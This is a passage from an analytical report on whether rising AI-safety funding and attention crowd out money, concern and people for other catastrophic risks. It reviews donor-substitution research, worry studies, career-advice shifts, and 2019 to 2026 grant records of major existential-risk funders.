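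The study's main weakness is that it couldn't detect whether donors cut gifts to charities in other states. Groups working on existential risk mostly raise money nationally or internationally, so the study could have missed cuts that may have affected groups like these. Its evidence on timing is stronger because it uses annual totals and most tornado deaths happen in spring. A donor who postponed a gift by a few months would usually have made it before the end of the year.

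### Where other gifts do fall

*Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?*, by Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues, tests whether charitable donations displace political ones. In the six weeks after a foreign natural disaster, donations to the American Red Cross rose by 34.9 per cent and political donations fell by 18.8 per cent. These percentages don't give a displacement rate, because the two kinds of giving start from different totals. Some donors may also have only postponed their political gifts beyond the six weeks, although a gift that arrives after election day is too late to help the campaign win.

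Still, the result affects how to interpret the other studies. If donors fund disaster relief partly by giving less to politicians, total giving to charity can rise without donors becoming more generous. Money for AI safety could likewise come partly from political giving.

The best evidence on slower changes comes from an American survey that interviewed the same households every two years. In *Does One Charitable Contribution Come at the Expense of Another?* (2011), Reinstein used the survey's 2001 to 2007 rounds. Households that gave more to one type of charity usually gave more to others, as one would expect if some people are richer or kinder. To account for this, Reinstein compared each household with itself over time to see whether it gave less than usual to other causes in a year when it gave more than usual to one.

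Many households that gave more to one cause gave less to another, and this pattern was strongest among larger donors. Changes in income are unlikely to explain it, because a pay rise would tend to increase all of a household's gifts. But the comparison doesn't account for other influences. For example, a family whose child leaves school may stop giving to the school and start giving to a hospital without either change causing the other.

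Reinstein suggests that small donors mostly respond to passing events and personal appeals, while larger donors compare several charities. If so, larger donors would be the better guide to how a foundation behaves. However, the British account holders also gave heavily, with more than half in the top tenth of donors nationally, and their other charities lost little or nothing overall. The results may differ because different things prompted the extra giving. A disaster creates a new need and fades from the news within weeks, while a household that changes its giving between surveys may have changed its mind about what deserves support.

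### When someone else pays for the same cause

There is far more research on whether private donors give less when a government funds the same charity. It is relevant to whether existing AI donors would give less when a new donor arrives, which would free their money for other risks, but it doesn't measure displacement between causes.

*Government support and charitable donations* (De Wit and Bekkers, 2017) combined the results of earlier studies. In about two-thirds of the estimates, donations were lower where government support was higher. On average, an extra dollar of government support reduced private gifts by 64 cents in experiments but raised them by 6 cents in studies of real donations.

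Part of the gap arises because people can't respond to a grant they don't know about. Participants in an experiment see the grant on a screen, but most real donors don't know how much governments give to charities, according to a 2005 survey cited in *Heterogeneity in Crowding-out* (de Wit, Bekkers and Broese van Groenou, 2017).

The gap also reflects problems with data from outside the laboratory. Governments and private donors often respond to the same events, so a famine can raise both kinds of funding and hide any crowding out. Meer and Tajali (2021) found a similar pattern on DonorsChoose, where the raw data showed that schools with bigger public budgets received more in donations. When the researchers used only budget changes unrelated to donors' generosity, they found that bigger budgets reduced donations. The effect was small compared with the budgets themselves.

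Unlike the charities in an experiment, real charities can also react to a grant. They may present it as proof of their quality and attract more donors, or they may stop asking for money. Andreoni and Payne tried to separate the effect of reduced fundraising from donors' own decisions. They began with arts and social service organisations, in work Andreoni describes in the NBER's *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*. In a later study of more than 8,000 charities, *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?* (2011), they found that a dollar of government grants reduced private donations by about 75 cents, almost entirely because the charities cut their fundraising. Donors who still received appeals hardly changed what they gave.

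The DonorsChoose result has the same cause. Donations fell only because teachers in better-funded schools posted fewer requests.

A fall in donations after a grant is weak evidence that donors noticed the grant, because the charity may have cut back its fundraising. A charity that loses a grant can fundraise more, as ALLFED did with its emergency appeal, and recover some of the money. Funders can keep grantees fundraising by making their grants conditional on other donations, as SFF does with its matching pledges.

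There is less evidence about where withdrawn gifts go. De Wit (2017) compared 19 countries in *Government Expenditures and Philanthropic Donations* and found that those with higher public spending on health and social protection had more private giving to the environment, international aid and the arts. He calls this "crosswise crowding-in". If the same happened with existential risks, government spending on AI safety would increase private giving to neglected fields such as food resilience. But countries differ in many ways besides their public spending, and de Wit doesn't consider the evidence conclusive.

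### From households to foundations

None of these studies isolates the decisions of a large foundation. The table puts the tests of competing causes side by side.

| Study | What raised giving to one cause | Period | Effect on other gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinstein, experiment | A change in the terms of giving | One experiment | Fell by 37 cents per dollar, or 80 cents where people gave to both |
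| Meer, DonorsChoose | Matching money | During the match and afterwards | No fall in gifts to similar requests |
| Adena and Hager | Facebook videos | Campaign and the weeks after | Some fall at similar charities |
| Scharf and colleagues, disasters | National appeals | 20 weeks | No clear change overall, 5% fall at health charities |
| Scharf and colleagues, telethons | One-night broadcasts | 10 weeks | Rose |
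| Deryugina and Marx | Tornado deaths | Annual totals | No fall at charities near the donors |
| Yildirim and colleagues | Foreign disasters | 6 weeks | Political gifts fell by 18.8% |
| Reinstein, household survey | Changes between survey rounds | 2001 to 2007 | Fell in many cases, most among larger donors |

The studies that find little or no displacement mostly involve a sudden event or a big public appeal. Households can pay for these donations by cutting other spending or using savings, since donations are a small part of what most of them spend. A foundation has no household spending to cut, so it can increase its total giving only by drawing on its endowment or its donors' wealth. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn could both give more from their fortunes. But when a foundation sets its budget before choosing its grants, its total giving can't rise to offset substitution between causes,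 as it did in the study by Scharf and colleagues.

Foundations also resemble laboratory participants more than households in several ways. Their staff compare applications side by side and know roughly what other funders have funded. Many foundations support several risks at once, so Reinstein's 0.80 is probably a better guide than his 0.37 to one that funds both AI and nuclear work. Because staff know about other funders' grants, the 64 cents from the experiments on government grants may also describe foundations better than the field average, which comes largely from donors who didn't know about the grants. The 64-cent figure is more favourable to the other risks, since it implies that AI funders would give less to AI when a large new AI donor arrived.

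A bigger difference is that an earthquake gives people a reason to help its victims but no reason to think less of cancer research, while concern about AGI can also give funders a reason to value other causes less. A funder who comes to believe that AGI will arrive within a few years may decide that it matters more than a nuclear winter and that slow preparations for a nuclear winter will come too late. The household studies barely test this kind of change, although Reinstein's survey may pick up some of it. The low displacement rates they found could therefore understate how much a foundation would cut its other grants after changing its priorities.

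Similar causes probably compete more than dissimilar ones for foundation money too, although the evidence from household giving is mixed. Reinstein's experiment and the Facebook trial support this pattern. The DonorsChoose matches don't, and neither do the disaster appeals, which took money from health charities. Foundations, however, put AI, pandemics and nuclear war into one programme on catastrophic risk, with shared staff and often a shared budget, while global health has its own programme. A dollar they add to AI is therefore more likely to come from pandemic or nuclear work than from malaria nets. An individual donor, who has no such programme, might take it from malaria nets instead.

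Short-run shifts in a foundation's giving can also reverse, but over years rather than weeks. A funder may delay a nuclear grant until the following year while its staff deal with a rush of AI proposals. The field's total funding over several years would then show no loss.

Some falls in giving may not reverse, though. The British donors gave less to other charities in the second month because they had already given more in the first. A foundation that cuts its nuclear programme because it now thinks AI matters more hasn't made any grants early, so it has no reason to make up the difference later.

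## Surveys and experiments on attention, concern and career choice

A foundation's nuclear officer may stop making grants because she now fears AI more than nuclear war and her concern about nuclear war has fallen, or because she is as concerned as before but gives so much attention to AI that she never gets to the nuclear proposals. Concern and attention can also shift among voters, journalists and people choosing a career. If enough of them shift, other risks could lose funding or the people needed to spend it.

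### Two theories of a limited supply

The psychologist Elke Weber proposed in the 1990s that people have a "finite pool of worry", so when they become more anxious about one threat, they become less anxious about others. Weber wanted to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls, and researchers later applied the idea to climate change. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025) review the evidence in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*. The recession that began in 2008 seems to have reduced concern about climate change in Britain and the United States. After the 2011 earthquake and nuclear disaster in Japan, as concern about some threats rose, concern about others fell. But a recession also makes climate policy harder to afford, so Britons and Americans may have become less concerned about climate change because of the policy's cost, not because they were more worried about the economy.

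Zhu (1992) argued in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* that public debate works in a similar way, and that any new issue joins it at the expense of another. An American evening newscast had 22 minutes for news, enough for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of the *New York Times* had room for about eight. Even when surveys let people name as many important issues as they liked, the average person named no more than four or five.

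Zhu turned this into an equation for how the share of people most concerned about an issue changes from week to week. With one competing issue it is:

change in P = b × M × Q − c × N × P

P is the share of people most concerned about the issue, and M is the number of news stories about it. Q and N are the same figures for the competing issue, and b and c measure how many people a story wins over. Suppose 20 per cent of people worry most about AI and 30 per cent about nuclear war, and each story about one issue wins over 1 per cent of the people who worry most about the other. In a week with ten stories about AI and two about nuclear war, the share who worry most about AI gains 3 points and loses 0.4. The share who worry most about nuclear war falls to 27.4 per cent, even though nuclear war has not become less dangerous.

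Zhu tested the equation on the federal deficit, the Gulf conflict and the recession, the three issues that most worried Americans between June 1990 and April 1991. He compared 16 national polls with coverage on the front page of the *New York Times* and on three television networks. Stories about the deficit drew concern away from the war, and vice versa. But stories about either one increased concern about the recession, probably because reporters speculated about how the war or the deficit would affect the economy.

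Stories about AI-designed pathogens could raise concern about pandemics in the same way. Volcanoes and crop disease come up less naturally in a story about AI.

However, the polls exaggerate the competition between issues. They asked people to name the most important problem facing the country, a type of question that usually allows only one or two answers. Someone who is as worried about the deficit as before will stop naming it once the war worries her more. A risk's share of total funding misleads in the same way, because it can fall even when funding for that risk hasn't. The test was also small. Zhu had to estimate values for the weeks between polls, and his three issues covered only 40 per cent of the answers people gave.

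### Climate concern during COVID-19

The pandemic was a better test, because a new threat took over the news within weeks for reasons unrelated to public opinion on the climate. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed 1,858 people in the UK in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. The survey had four measures of how serious people thought climate change was, and three did not change significantly. The fourth, about the danger to respondents and their families, fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. People had become very slightly more convinced that climate change was real and that humans were causing it. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world, 55 per cent chose climate change and 33 per cent COVID-19.

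Attention to climate change, however, fell. Tweets containing the word "climate" dropped from 0.145 per cent of the UK tweets in the sample in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 per cent between March and August 2020. This is again a share, so the number of climate tweets could have stayed level, but only if people had posted more than twice as much overall.

The survey can't show what people would have thought without the pandemic. School strikes and the Australian wildfires might have raised concern about climate change over those 14 months, and COVID-19 might have offset the rise. Evensen and colleagues thought this unlikely, because only about 3 per cent of respondents had joined a school strike or had a relative who did, and having heard of the strikes or the fires did not predict a change in respondents' views. A third of the people in the first survey didn't answer the second, which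 could affect the results if those who cared most about the climate were more likely to answer both.

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, measured worry and attention separately in the United States, Italy and China. An early poster of the study, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), lists about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. As worry about COVID-19 and attention to it rose, attention to climate change and terrorism fell, but worry about them did not. Attention to unemployment and the economy rose along with attention to COVID-19, much as war coverage had increased attention to the recession in 1990.

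When people became more worried about COVID-19, they also tended to become more worried about climate change. This is the opposite of what a finite pool predicts, although a bad month at home could have raised both worries. Some of the doubts about the finite pool come from researchers who had published evidence for it. Weber co-wrote this study, and Whitmarsh, who had found the effect of the 2008 recession in Britain, co-wrote the UK survey.

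Smirnov and Hsieh (2022), however, found in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* that people tweeted less about climate change when COVID-19 cases and deaths were higher, which fits a limit on attention. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025) provides some evidence that worry is limited too, because climate tweets also expressed less fear and anxiety during COVID-19 surges. The link was strongest in 2020 and had weakened by 2022, so a new threat may displace other concerns less once people have lived with it for a year or two. Tweets show what people choose to post, so the surveys are probably better evidence of what they privately worry about.

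Support for policy is more closely related to funding than worry is, but the evidence on it conflicts. Błaszczyk and Dyczek describe experiments by Genschel and colleagues in which mentioning COVID-19 or Russian aggression reduced Europeans' support for climate policies, compared with a message about climate change alone. Yet Rinscheid and Koos found that the war in Ukraine did not make Germans less willing to support climate action.

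Concern about climate change may have been unusually hard to displace by 2020. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry, which would explain why a recession reduced concern about it in 2008 and the pandemic did not. Nuclear winter and mirror bacteria are probably not permanent worries for most people, so concern about them could be easier to displace. On the other hand, COVID-19 threatened everyone's health and work at once, and few people have experienced AGI risk in a similar way.

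### An experiment with AI headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran the closest experiment on AI itself. They recruited 10,800 people through the survey platform Prolific for three studies between February and June 2024. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

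One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's current harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that writing quality would not differ between the groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

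The table compares people who read the existential headlines with the control group. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so some would look significant by chance. The last column corrects for this. Values under 0.05 are conventionally significant.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Corrected P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
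| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people see AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, which suggests they had taken the headlines in. The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in how much people thought immediate harms would matter, and the third study did not reproduce it. That study had no British participants, so it can't rule out a distraction effect in Britain, but one borderline result among so many tests is weak evidence of one. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate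 harms than existential ones.

None of this tests whether concern about AI reduces concern about pandemics or nuclear war. Concern about one harm from AI can raise concern about another. A reader who learns that AI could end civilisation may conclude that it is powerful enough that it could also spread more misinformation and take more jobs, but has much less reason to conclude anything about famine.

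Participants also rated each harm on its own scale, so they could score them all highly, whereas funders with a fixed budget have to make trade-offs. They answered right after reading five headlines, while funders and voters have seen years of news about AI.

Hoes and Gilardi list the importance of other societal issues among their outcomes, which is closer to measuring displacement between risks. Their article gives no result for it, but the data are public, so another researcher could run the comparison. In the University of Zurich's press release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The commentary *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and recommends assuming that claims of distraction are generally false. That assumption is reasonable for harms within AI, but the experiment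 gives no reason to extend it to risks unrelated to AI.

### The distraction claims of 2023

The experiment addressed a dispute that began in spring 2023. GPT-4 came out in March, and an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. On 30 May, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

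Critics soon complained that this attention was being taken from other problems. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that the editors of *Nature* wanted people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and turn to the risks AI poses now. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI, said that playing down existing harms diverts both resources and legislators' attention. Nick Clegg, then at Meta, also warned that speculative predictions could crowd out more immediate problems.

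Most of these critics meant AI's present harms, but a few meant other catastrophes. In *Noema* magazine, Blake Richards and three co-authors wrote that making extinction from AI a global priority would probably distract from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They pointed out that people take cues from one another about what to attend to, so public attention tends to concentrate on one issue. The *Washington Post* quoted critics who said that people worried about AI obsess "over one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others".

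On the Effective Altruism Forum, someone who works in AI governance used several public indicators to check critics' claim that concern about extinction draws attention away from AI's present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, which doesn't suggest that concern about extinction had displaced these issues. The UK's AI Safety Summit the following month fits the critics' claim better, since three of its four sessions on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk. Prominent critics of present-day AI gained Twitter followers at least as fast after the spring of 2023 as before.

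Google search data also showed little sign of distraction. For most of the people, organisations and topics in the analysis, the estimated effect of interest in existential risk on searches was too small to distinguish from zero. The estimate was −0.3 standard deviations for copyright and +0.3 for the Algorithmic Justice League. These estimates are reliable only if nothing except general interest in AI drives searches both for existential risk and for these subjects, which is hard to believe. A Senate hearing that covered both extinction and bias, for example, would lead people to search for both.

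Grants are the most relevant indicator here. The table shows what the Ford Foundation gave to two groups that work on AI's present harms.

| Recipient | Grant in 2021 | Grant in August 2023 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | $0.57 million over 5 years | $1.33 million over 3 years | From $0.11 million to $0.44 million |
| Distributed AI Research Institute | $1.00 million over 3 years | $1.10 million over 2 years | From $0.33 million to $0.55 million |

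In November 2023, ten American philanthropies also announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. But grants take months to arrange, so Ford may have begun work on the 2023 grants before the wave of publicity. Nobody knows how large the grants would have been without the publicity.

AI safety's main funders were also different foundations, so it wasn't competing with work on algorithmic bias for one budget. It did share a budget with the nuclear and food-resilience groups that relied on the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Ford grants are therefore good news for people who feared that talk of extinction would take funding from work on algorithmic bias, but they provide almost no evidence about ALLFED.

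### People as a scarce resource

A person can worry about AI and pandemics at once but can't work full-time on both, so career advice that favors AI could draw people away from other fields more directly than concern about AI could. In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), the careers adviser 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. It had ranked AI as the top problem since 2016 but had continued to research other causes.

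80,000 Hours gave three main reasons for focusing on AI. It thinks AGI by 2030 is plausible, it sees a chance to influence AGI before laws and norms become fixed, and it did not have enough staff to cover AI well alongside everything else. It also admitted that other areas "will be more neglected" as a result. Its old articles stay online, but it will do little or no new research on careers outside AI.

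The same announcement shows how much displacement can vary inside one organisation. 80,000 Hours will keep listing jobs in other fields on its job board, though with a higher standard for inclusion, because adding them takes little away from finding AI jobs. An article about nuclear careers would use time that a writer could have spent on AGI. In terms of staff time, the displacement rate is therefore close to 0 for job listings and close to 1 for articles. The organisation still gives biosecurity some coverage where AI affects it, and has also made room for mirror bacteria.

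Some readers were dismayed. One replied that a careers service with a 13-year reputation would be very hard to replace, and that small new projects couldn't fill the gap soon. She argued that short timelines make nuclear and biosecurity experts more valuable, because a nuclear war or pandemic would be especially dangerous when the world is about to build AGI. She would have preferred a separate organisation for AGI. *80 000 hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community* objects more to the process, criticising it for too little transparency and consultation.

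Another critic, who works on AI full-time, thought a central organisation shouldn't commit entirely to one cause when people disagree so much about which matters most. He cited a survey in which about 30 per cent of people in effective altruism said they wouldn't have got involved if the movement hadn't focused on their top cause. If that holds for careers advice, a narrower service might lose people who would have come for advice about pandemics and later moved to AI, so AI safety would lose them too.

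Staff at 80,000 Hours replied that its website didn't reflect how urgent they thought AI was, and that they had to decide how to use the staff and site they had. They agreed that nuclear and biological risks remain important and said they had updated their material on both the year before. One accepted that the organization's audience might shrink, but hoped that urgency would attract new people, including older ones.

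How much the other fields lose depends on what 80,000 Hours' readers would have done otherwise. Suppose 100 more people go into AI safety because of the new advice. If 10 of them would have gone into biosecurity, 5 into nuclear work and the rest into consulting or global health, work on other existential risks loses 15 people, a displacement rate of 0.15. Other careers services could make up some of that loss. 80,000 Hours named Probably Good as one, and said it would welcome a new organisation for biosecurity and nuclear careers.

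The effect is likely to show up slowly. A mid-career nuclear analyst won't retrain because 80,000 Hours changed its front page, but a student who has not yet chosen a field might never hear about nuclear work. This matters because 80,000 Hours was, by its own account, still one of the main ways into the effective altruism community up to mid-2025. The shortage would appear some years later, when employers in these fields try to hire experienced people.

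Its job board won't be a reliable guide to any of this. The organisation is applying a higher standard to jobs outside AI, so the number of nuclear listings could fall even if nuclear employers advertise as many posts as before.

### From attention to money

Zhu saw the government budget as the last stage of a process that runs from interest groups through the media and the public to policymakers. The links between these stages are weaker than that suggests. In *Credible Threat*, a survey about coronavirus and climate change, people who saw a greater threat from either one were more likely to support government spending on research to reduce it. But respondents can support research on both without giving anything up, while a finance ministry has to find the money and legislators have limited time.

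Public opinion matters still less to private funders. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation over AI, and that people respond more to job losses and harm to mental health. They work for advocacy and policy groups and tested their messages on 1,063 people. Yet funding for AGI risk grew rapidly over the same period. A few wealthy donors and their staff had become convinced of the risk, and they didn't need the public to agree. Similarly, the few foundations that fund work on nuclear war could lose interest even if the public stayed as worried about it as ever.

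Small donors are more exposed to the news. If they mostly respond to passing events, as Reinstein suggests, they could stop giving to reduce a risk once it drops out of the headlines, even if they still worry about it.

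## Grant records of the main existential-risk funders, 2019 to 2026

The main private funders of work on existential risk publish much of what they give, so anyone can check whether money for other risks fell as money for AI rose. The table uses Coefficient Giving's own totals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists its grants without sorting them by risk, so the SFF figures are one analyst's best guesses.

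| Funder | Period | AI | Biosecurity | Other catastrophic risks | Biosecurity as a share of AI plus biosecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 2024 | $168 million | $30 million | no figure | 15% |
| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | $351 million | $65 million | no figure | 16% |
| Coefficient Giving | 2026 | over $1 billion expected for the full year | over $150 million by about September | no figure | periods differ |
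| SFF | 2025 | $29.4 million | $2.6 million | $0.16 million | 8% |

### Coefficient Giving since 2024

Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants have grown at least as fast as its AI grants since 2024. They grew by 117 per cent in 2025, slightly faster than its grants for AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field). By about September 2026, biosecurity grants had reached five times their 2024 level.

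If biosecurity grants keep up their pace from the first eight months of 2026, they will total about $225 million for the year, and biosecurity's share will be 18 per cent. Dividing the two figures for 2026 gives 13 per cent, but that compares part of a year with a whole one. Either percentage could be well off, because large grants come irregularly. In August alone Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. In March its chief executive, Alexander Berger, had warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026.

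The one-funder model predicts a steady share of a growing total when the budget grows and the foundation's view of the two causes stays the same. If fear of early AGI has made Coefficient Giving value AI work more, it seems to have increased the value it places on biosecurity by about as much.

Rising grants don't rule out displacement. If AI grants would otherwise have stayed at $168 million in 2025, the boom added $183 million. The displacement rate would then be 1 only if biosecurity would have received $248 million that year without the boom, more than eight times as much as in 2024, which is hard to believe of a foundation that was short of staff. If biosecurity grants would instead have tripled to $90 million, the rate would be about 0.14.

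The foundation's other causes gained too, at least taken together. Coefficient Giving's total giving rose by over 50 per cent in 2025 to over $1 billion, an increase of at least $333 million. AI and biosecurity account for $218 million of that, which leaves at least $115 million for everything else. (The remainder may include grants on AI policy, if the foundation left them out of its AI figure.)

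However, much of the remainder may be money that could never have gone to AI. Donors other than Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, gave over $200 million in 2025, more than twice as much as the year before, so they account for at least $100 million of the increase. Berger (2025) explained in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that such donors care about different causes and that their dollars are "not fungible". If none of their extra money went to AI or biosecurity, Good Ventures' own spending on its other causes may hardly have risen. AI might then have displaced some of that spending, mostly on global health and animal welfare rather than on other existential risks.

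Nearly every fund at Coefficient Giving has a larger budget in 2026, although Berger wrote in a March letter that the foundation still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions". The biggest change outside AI is in global health. According to EA Funds, which runs pooled funds for donors, Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion. Coefficient Giving described this $825 million increase as a one-off surge. AI grants are on track to grow by about $650 million or more.

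The foundation has eased its shortage of staff time by shortening its investigations, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its main investigator. It has also moved towards bigger grants, which take less staff time per dollar. Most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million date from 2026, including $160 million for Resolution, a new AI alignment research group. Bigger grants favour fields that already have large organisations or founders ready to build them.

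### Coefficient Giving before 2024

The comparison looks worse for other risks if it starts in 2022. In one count of the foundation's public database, which used the foundation's own labels, biosecurity received 22 per cent as much as AI in 2024. From 2022 to 2024, grants for non-AI extinction risks averaged as much as half of the AI grants. So the other risks' share fell, but we can't tell from this whether they received fewer dollars.

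The count also depends on how the analyst classifies the Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building programme. It received 15.7 per cent of the foundation's grants in 2024, compared with 18.4 per cent for AI, and about half of that money appeared to fund AI work. Counting that half as AI lowers biosecurity's share from 22 per cent to 15 per cent.

Even AI funding did not grow steadily in those years. In *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, 22tom (2024) counted $28 million of technical AI safety grants in the public database of Open Philanthropy (OP, now Coefficient Giving) by October 2024, down from a peak in 2022. The part-year count exaggerates the fall. Berger later put the 2024 total at roughly $50 million, and a year after that he put it at $46 million. If the full-year figure was still below the 2022 peak, growth in technical AI safety grants can't explain losses in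 other fields between 2022 and 2024, though grants for AI policy might.

Berger came to think that spending on technical AI safety in 2024 had been too slow. He blamed trouble hiring senior staff and disappointment with what earlier grants had achieved, neither of which involves competition from other risks. Some of the jump in 2025 was an attempt to make up for the slow spending in 2024.

Extending biosecurity's earlier funding trend to estimate what it would have received without the AI boom could produce a large error, as a similar projection did for AI. Grilo (2022), in *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, fitted a straight line to the foundation's past AI grants, which had grown by about $9 million a year, and projected $105 million for 2025. The foundation reported $351 million. The two figures don't cover exactly the same grants, but that can hardly explain the gap. Even before the boom,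 the line had accounted for only 40 per cent of the variation between years.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The analyst who sorted SFF's 2025 grants looked briefly at the websites of all 89 recipients and assigned each to one or two causes. The minimum for a cause includes only grants to organisations that the analyst was confident worked mainly or entirely on it. The maximum also includes the full grant to every organisation assigned to that cause and one other. The best guess is the average of the minimum and maximum.

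| Cause | Minimum | Maximum | Best guess | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $28.17 million | $30.62 million | $29.40 million | 86% |
| Biosecurity | $2.25 million | $2.88 million | $2.57 million | 7.5% |
| Other catastrophic risks | $0.03 million | $0.29 million | $0.16 million | 0.5% |
| Various | $1.32 million | $2.89 million | $2.11 million | 6% |

The method is rough, but the fund's own list supports it. Survival and Flourishing Fund evaluators recommended $1.5 million for SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, and $754,000 for the biosecurity group SecureBio. Together these equal the analyst's minimum for biosecurity. The $30,000 minimum for other catastrophic risks equals ALLFED's grant. AI received most of the money under any plausible reclassification.

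Most of the $9.7 million in matching pledges was for AI groups, including $1.4 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. If every pledge lapsed, AI would still receive about 80 per cent of the remaining funding.

The fund recommended $14 million more than the top of its expected range, but at most $292,000 of the total went to the other catastrophic risks, so a tight budget doesn't explain why they received so little. Either few groups applied, or the evaluators thought extra money would do more good elsewhere.

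The analyst's impression was that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) used to support a wider range of causes, with more funding for work on nuclear war and on resilience to all kinds of catastrophe, and that progress in AI had changed this. The analyst had not broken down earlier years as carefully. A compilation of SFF records gives yearly totals, labeled as revenue, which allow a partial test. The table shows what share of each year's total would equal the dollar amount that the other catastrophic risks received in 2025.

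| Year | SFF total | Share equal to $161,000 | Share equal to $292,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1.9 million | 8.5% | 15.4% |
| 2020 | $5.7 million | 2.8% | 5.1% |
| 2021 | $19.6 million | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| 2022 | $22.4 million | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| 2023 | $31.7 million | 0.5% | 0.9% |

If these risks received more than 1.5 per cent of the money in any year from 2021 to 2023, they received more dollars that year than in 2025, even using the analyst's maximum estimate for 2025. They seem likely to have exceeded that share, because SFF was ALLFED's main supporter for years, but the yearly totals can't confirm it. The test is much weaker for 2019 and 2020, when the whole fund was small. SFF publishes its earlier grants, so someone could apply the analyst's method to them, classifying each organisation by what it did at the time because some former grantees have since switched to AI.

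### The pooled funds that closed in 2026

Two funds through which small donors supported work on several catastrophic risks closed in 2026. The larger was the Long-Term Future Fund, which had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million. EA Funds has replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which for now supports biosecurity and nuclear work only where AI is involved. It says this is because it currently sees fewer opportunities in those fields and has little in-house expertise in them.

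The old managers also left because AI safety had many more funders than before. Their lead explained in the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that few others funded it in 2017 but many do now. The managers also had other work that seemed more valuable. Some of the grants the lead most wanted to make, such as those to individuals or for-profit companies, created legal and reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which houses EA Funds.

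None of this implies that nuclear war or pandemics matter less than the managers used to think. Those fields also lose less than the rule change suggests, because the Long-Term Future Fund gave away roughly $4 million a year and in practice had already become mostly an AI fund. About $2.8 million of its remaining balance will go to existing applicants and longtermist projects, again mostly on AI, and about $0.9 million will go to its successor.

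Biosecurity and nuclear researchers lose a place to apply for a first grant. The old fund accepted applications from individuals at any time, without an introduction. Its successor says that a first $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project happens, but a young researcher with an idea about nuclear escalation can no longer apply there for that money unless the idea involves AI. The effect on total funding is tiny, though fewer people may start work in these fields.

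Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* (2026) explains the other closure. Since August 2022, the fund had granted more than $3.5 million from over 2,000 donors for work on advanced AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. Longview says that running a public fund for several causes takes sustained time and attention, and that its own strength is advising major donors. It still runs a separate fund for nuclear weapons policy.

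The charity Giving What We Can had relied on these two funds to allocate money from its Risks and Resilience Fund. According to *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), it approached eight possible replacements, but only Longview's nuclear fund was ready for evaluation. If that evaluation goes well, nuclear policy will probably receive a share of the donations made from October 2026. The charity will hold the rest until it finishes another set of evaluations in early 2027, so for a few months small donors who give through this fund may support nuclear work but not AI work.

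### Funding other risks only where they involve AI

The Transformative AI Fund's rule is an example of AI-intersection funding. Under such a rule, a study of whether chatbots could help someone build a pathogen would qualify, but a stockpile of masks presumably would not. The rule makes sense for a small team that knows AI well, since it can judge the AI part of a proposal without hiring a virologist. But it leaves out risks that AI barely affects, and it encourages everyone else to add AI to their plans. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, says that nonprofits tend to "reorient their programs toward where the money is" (The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*).

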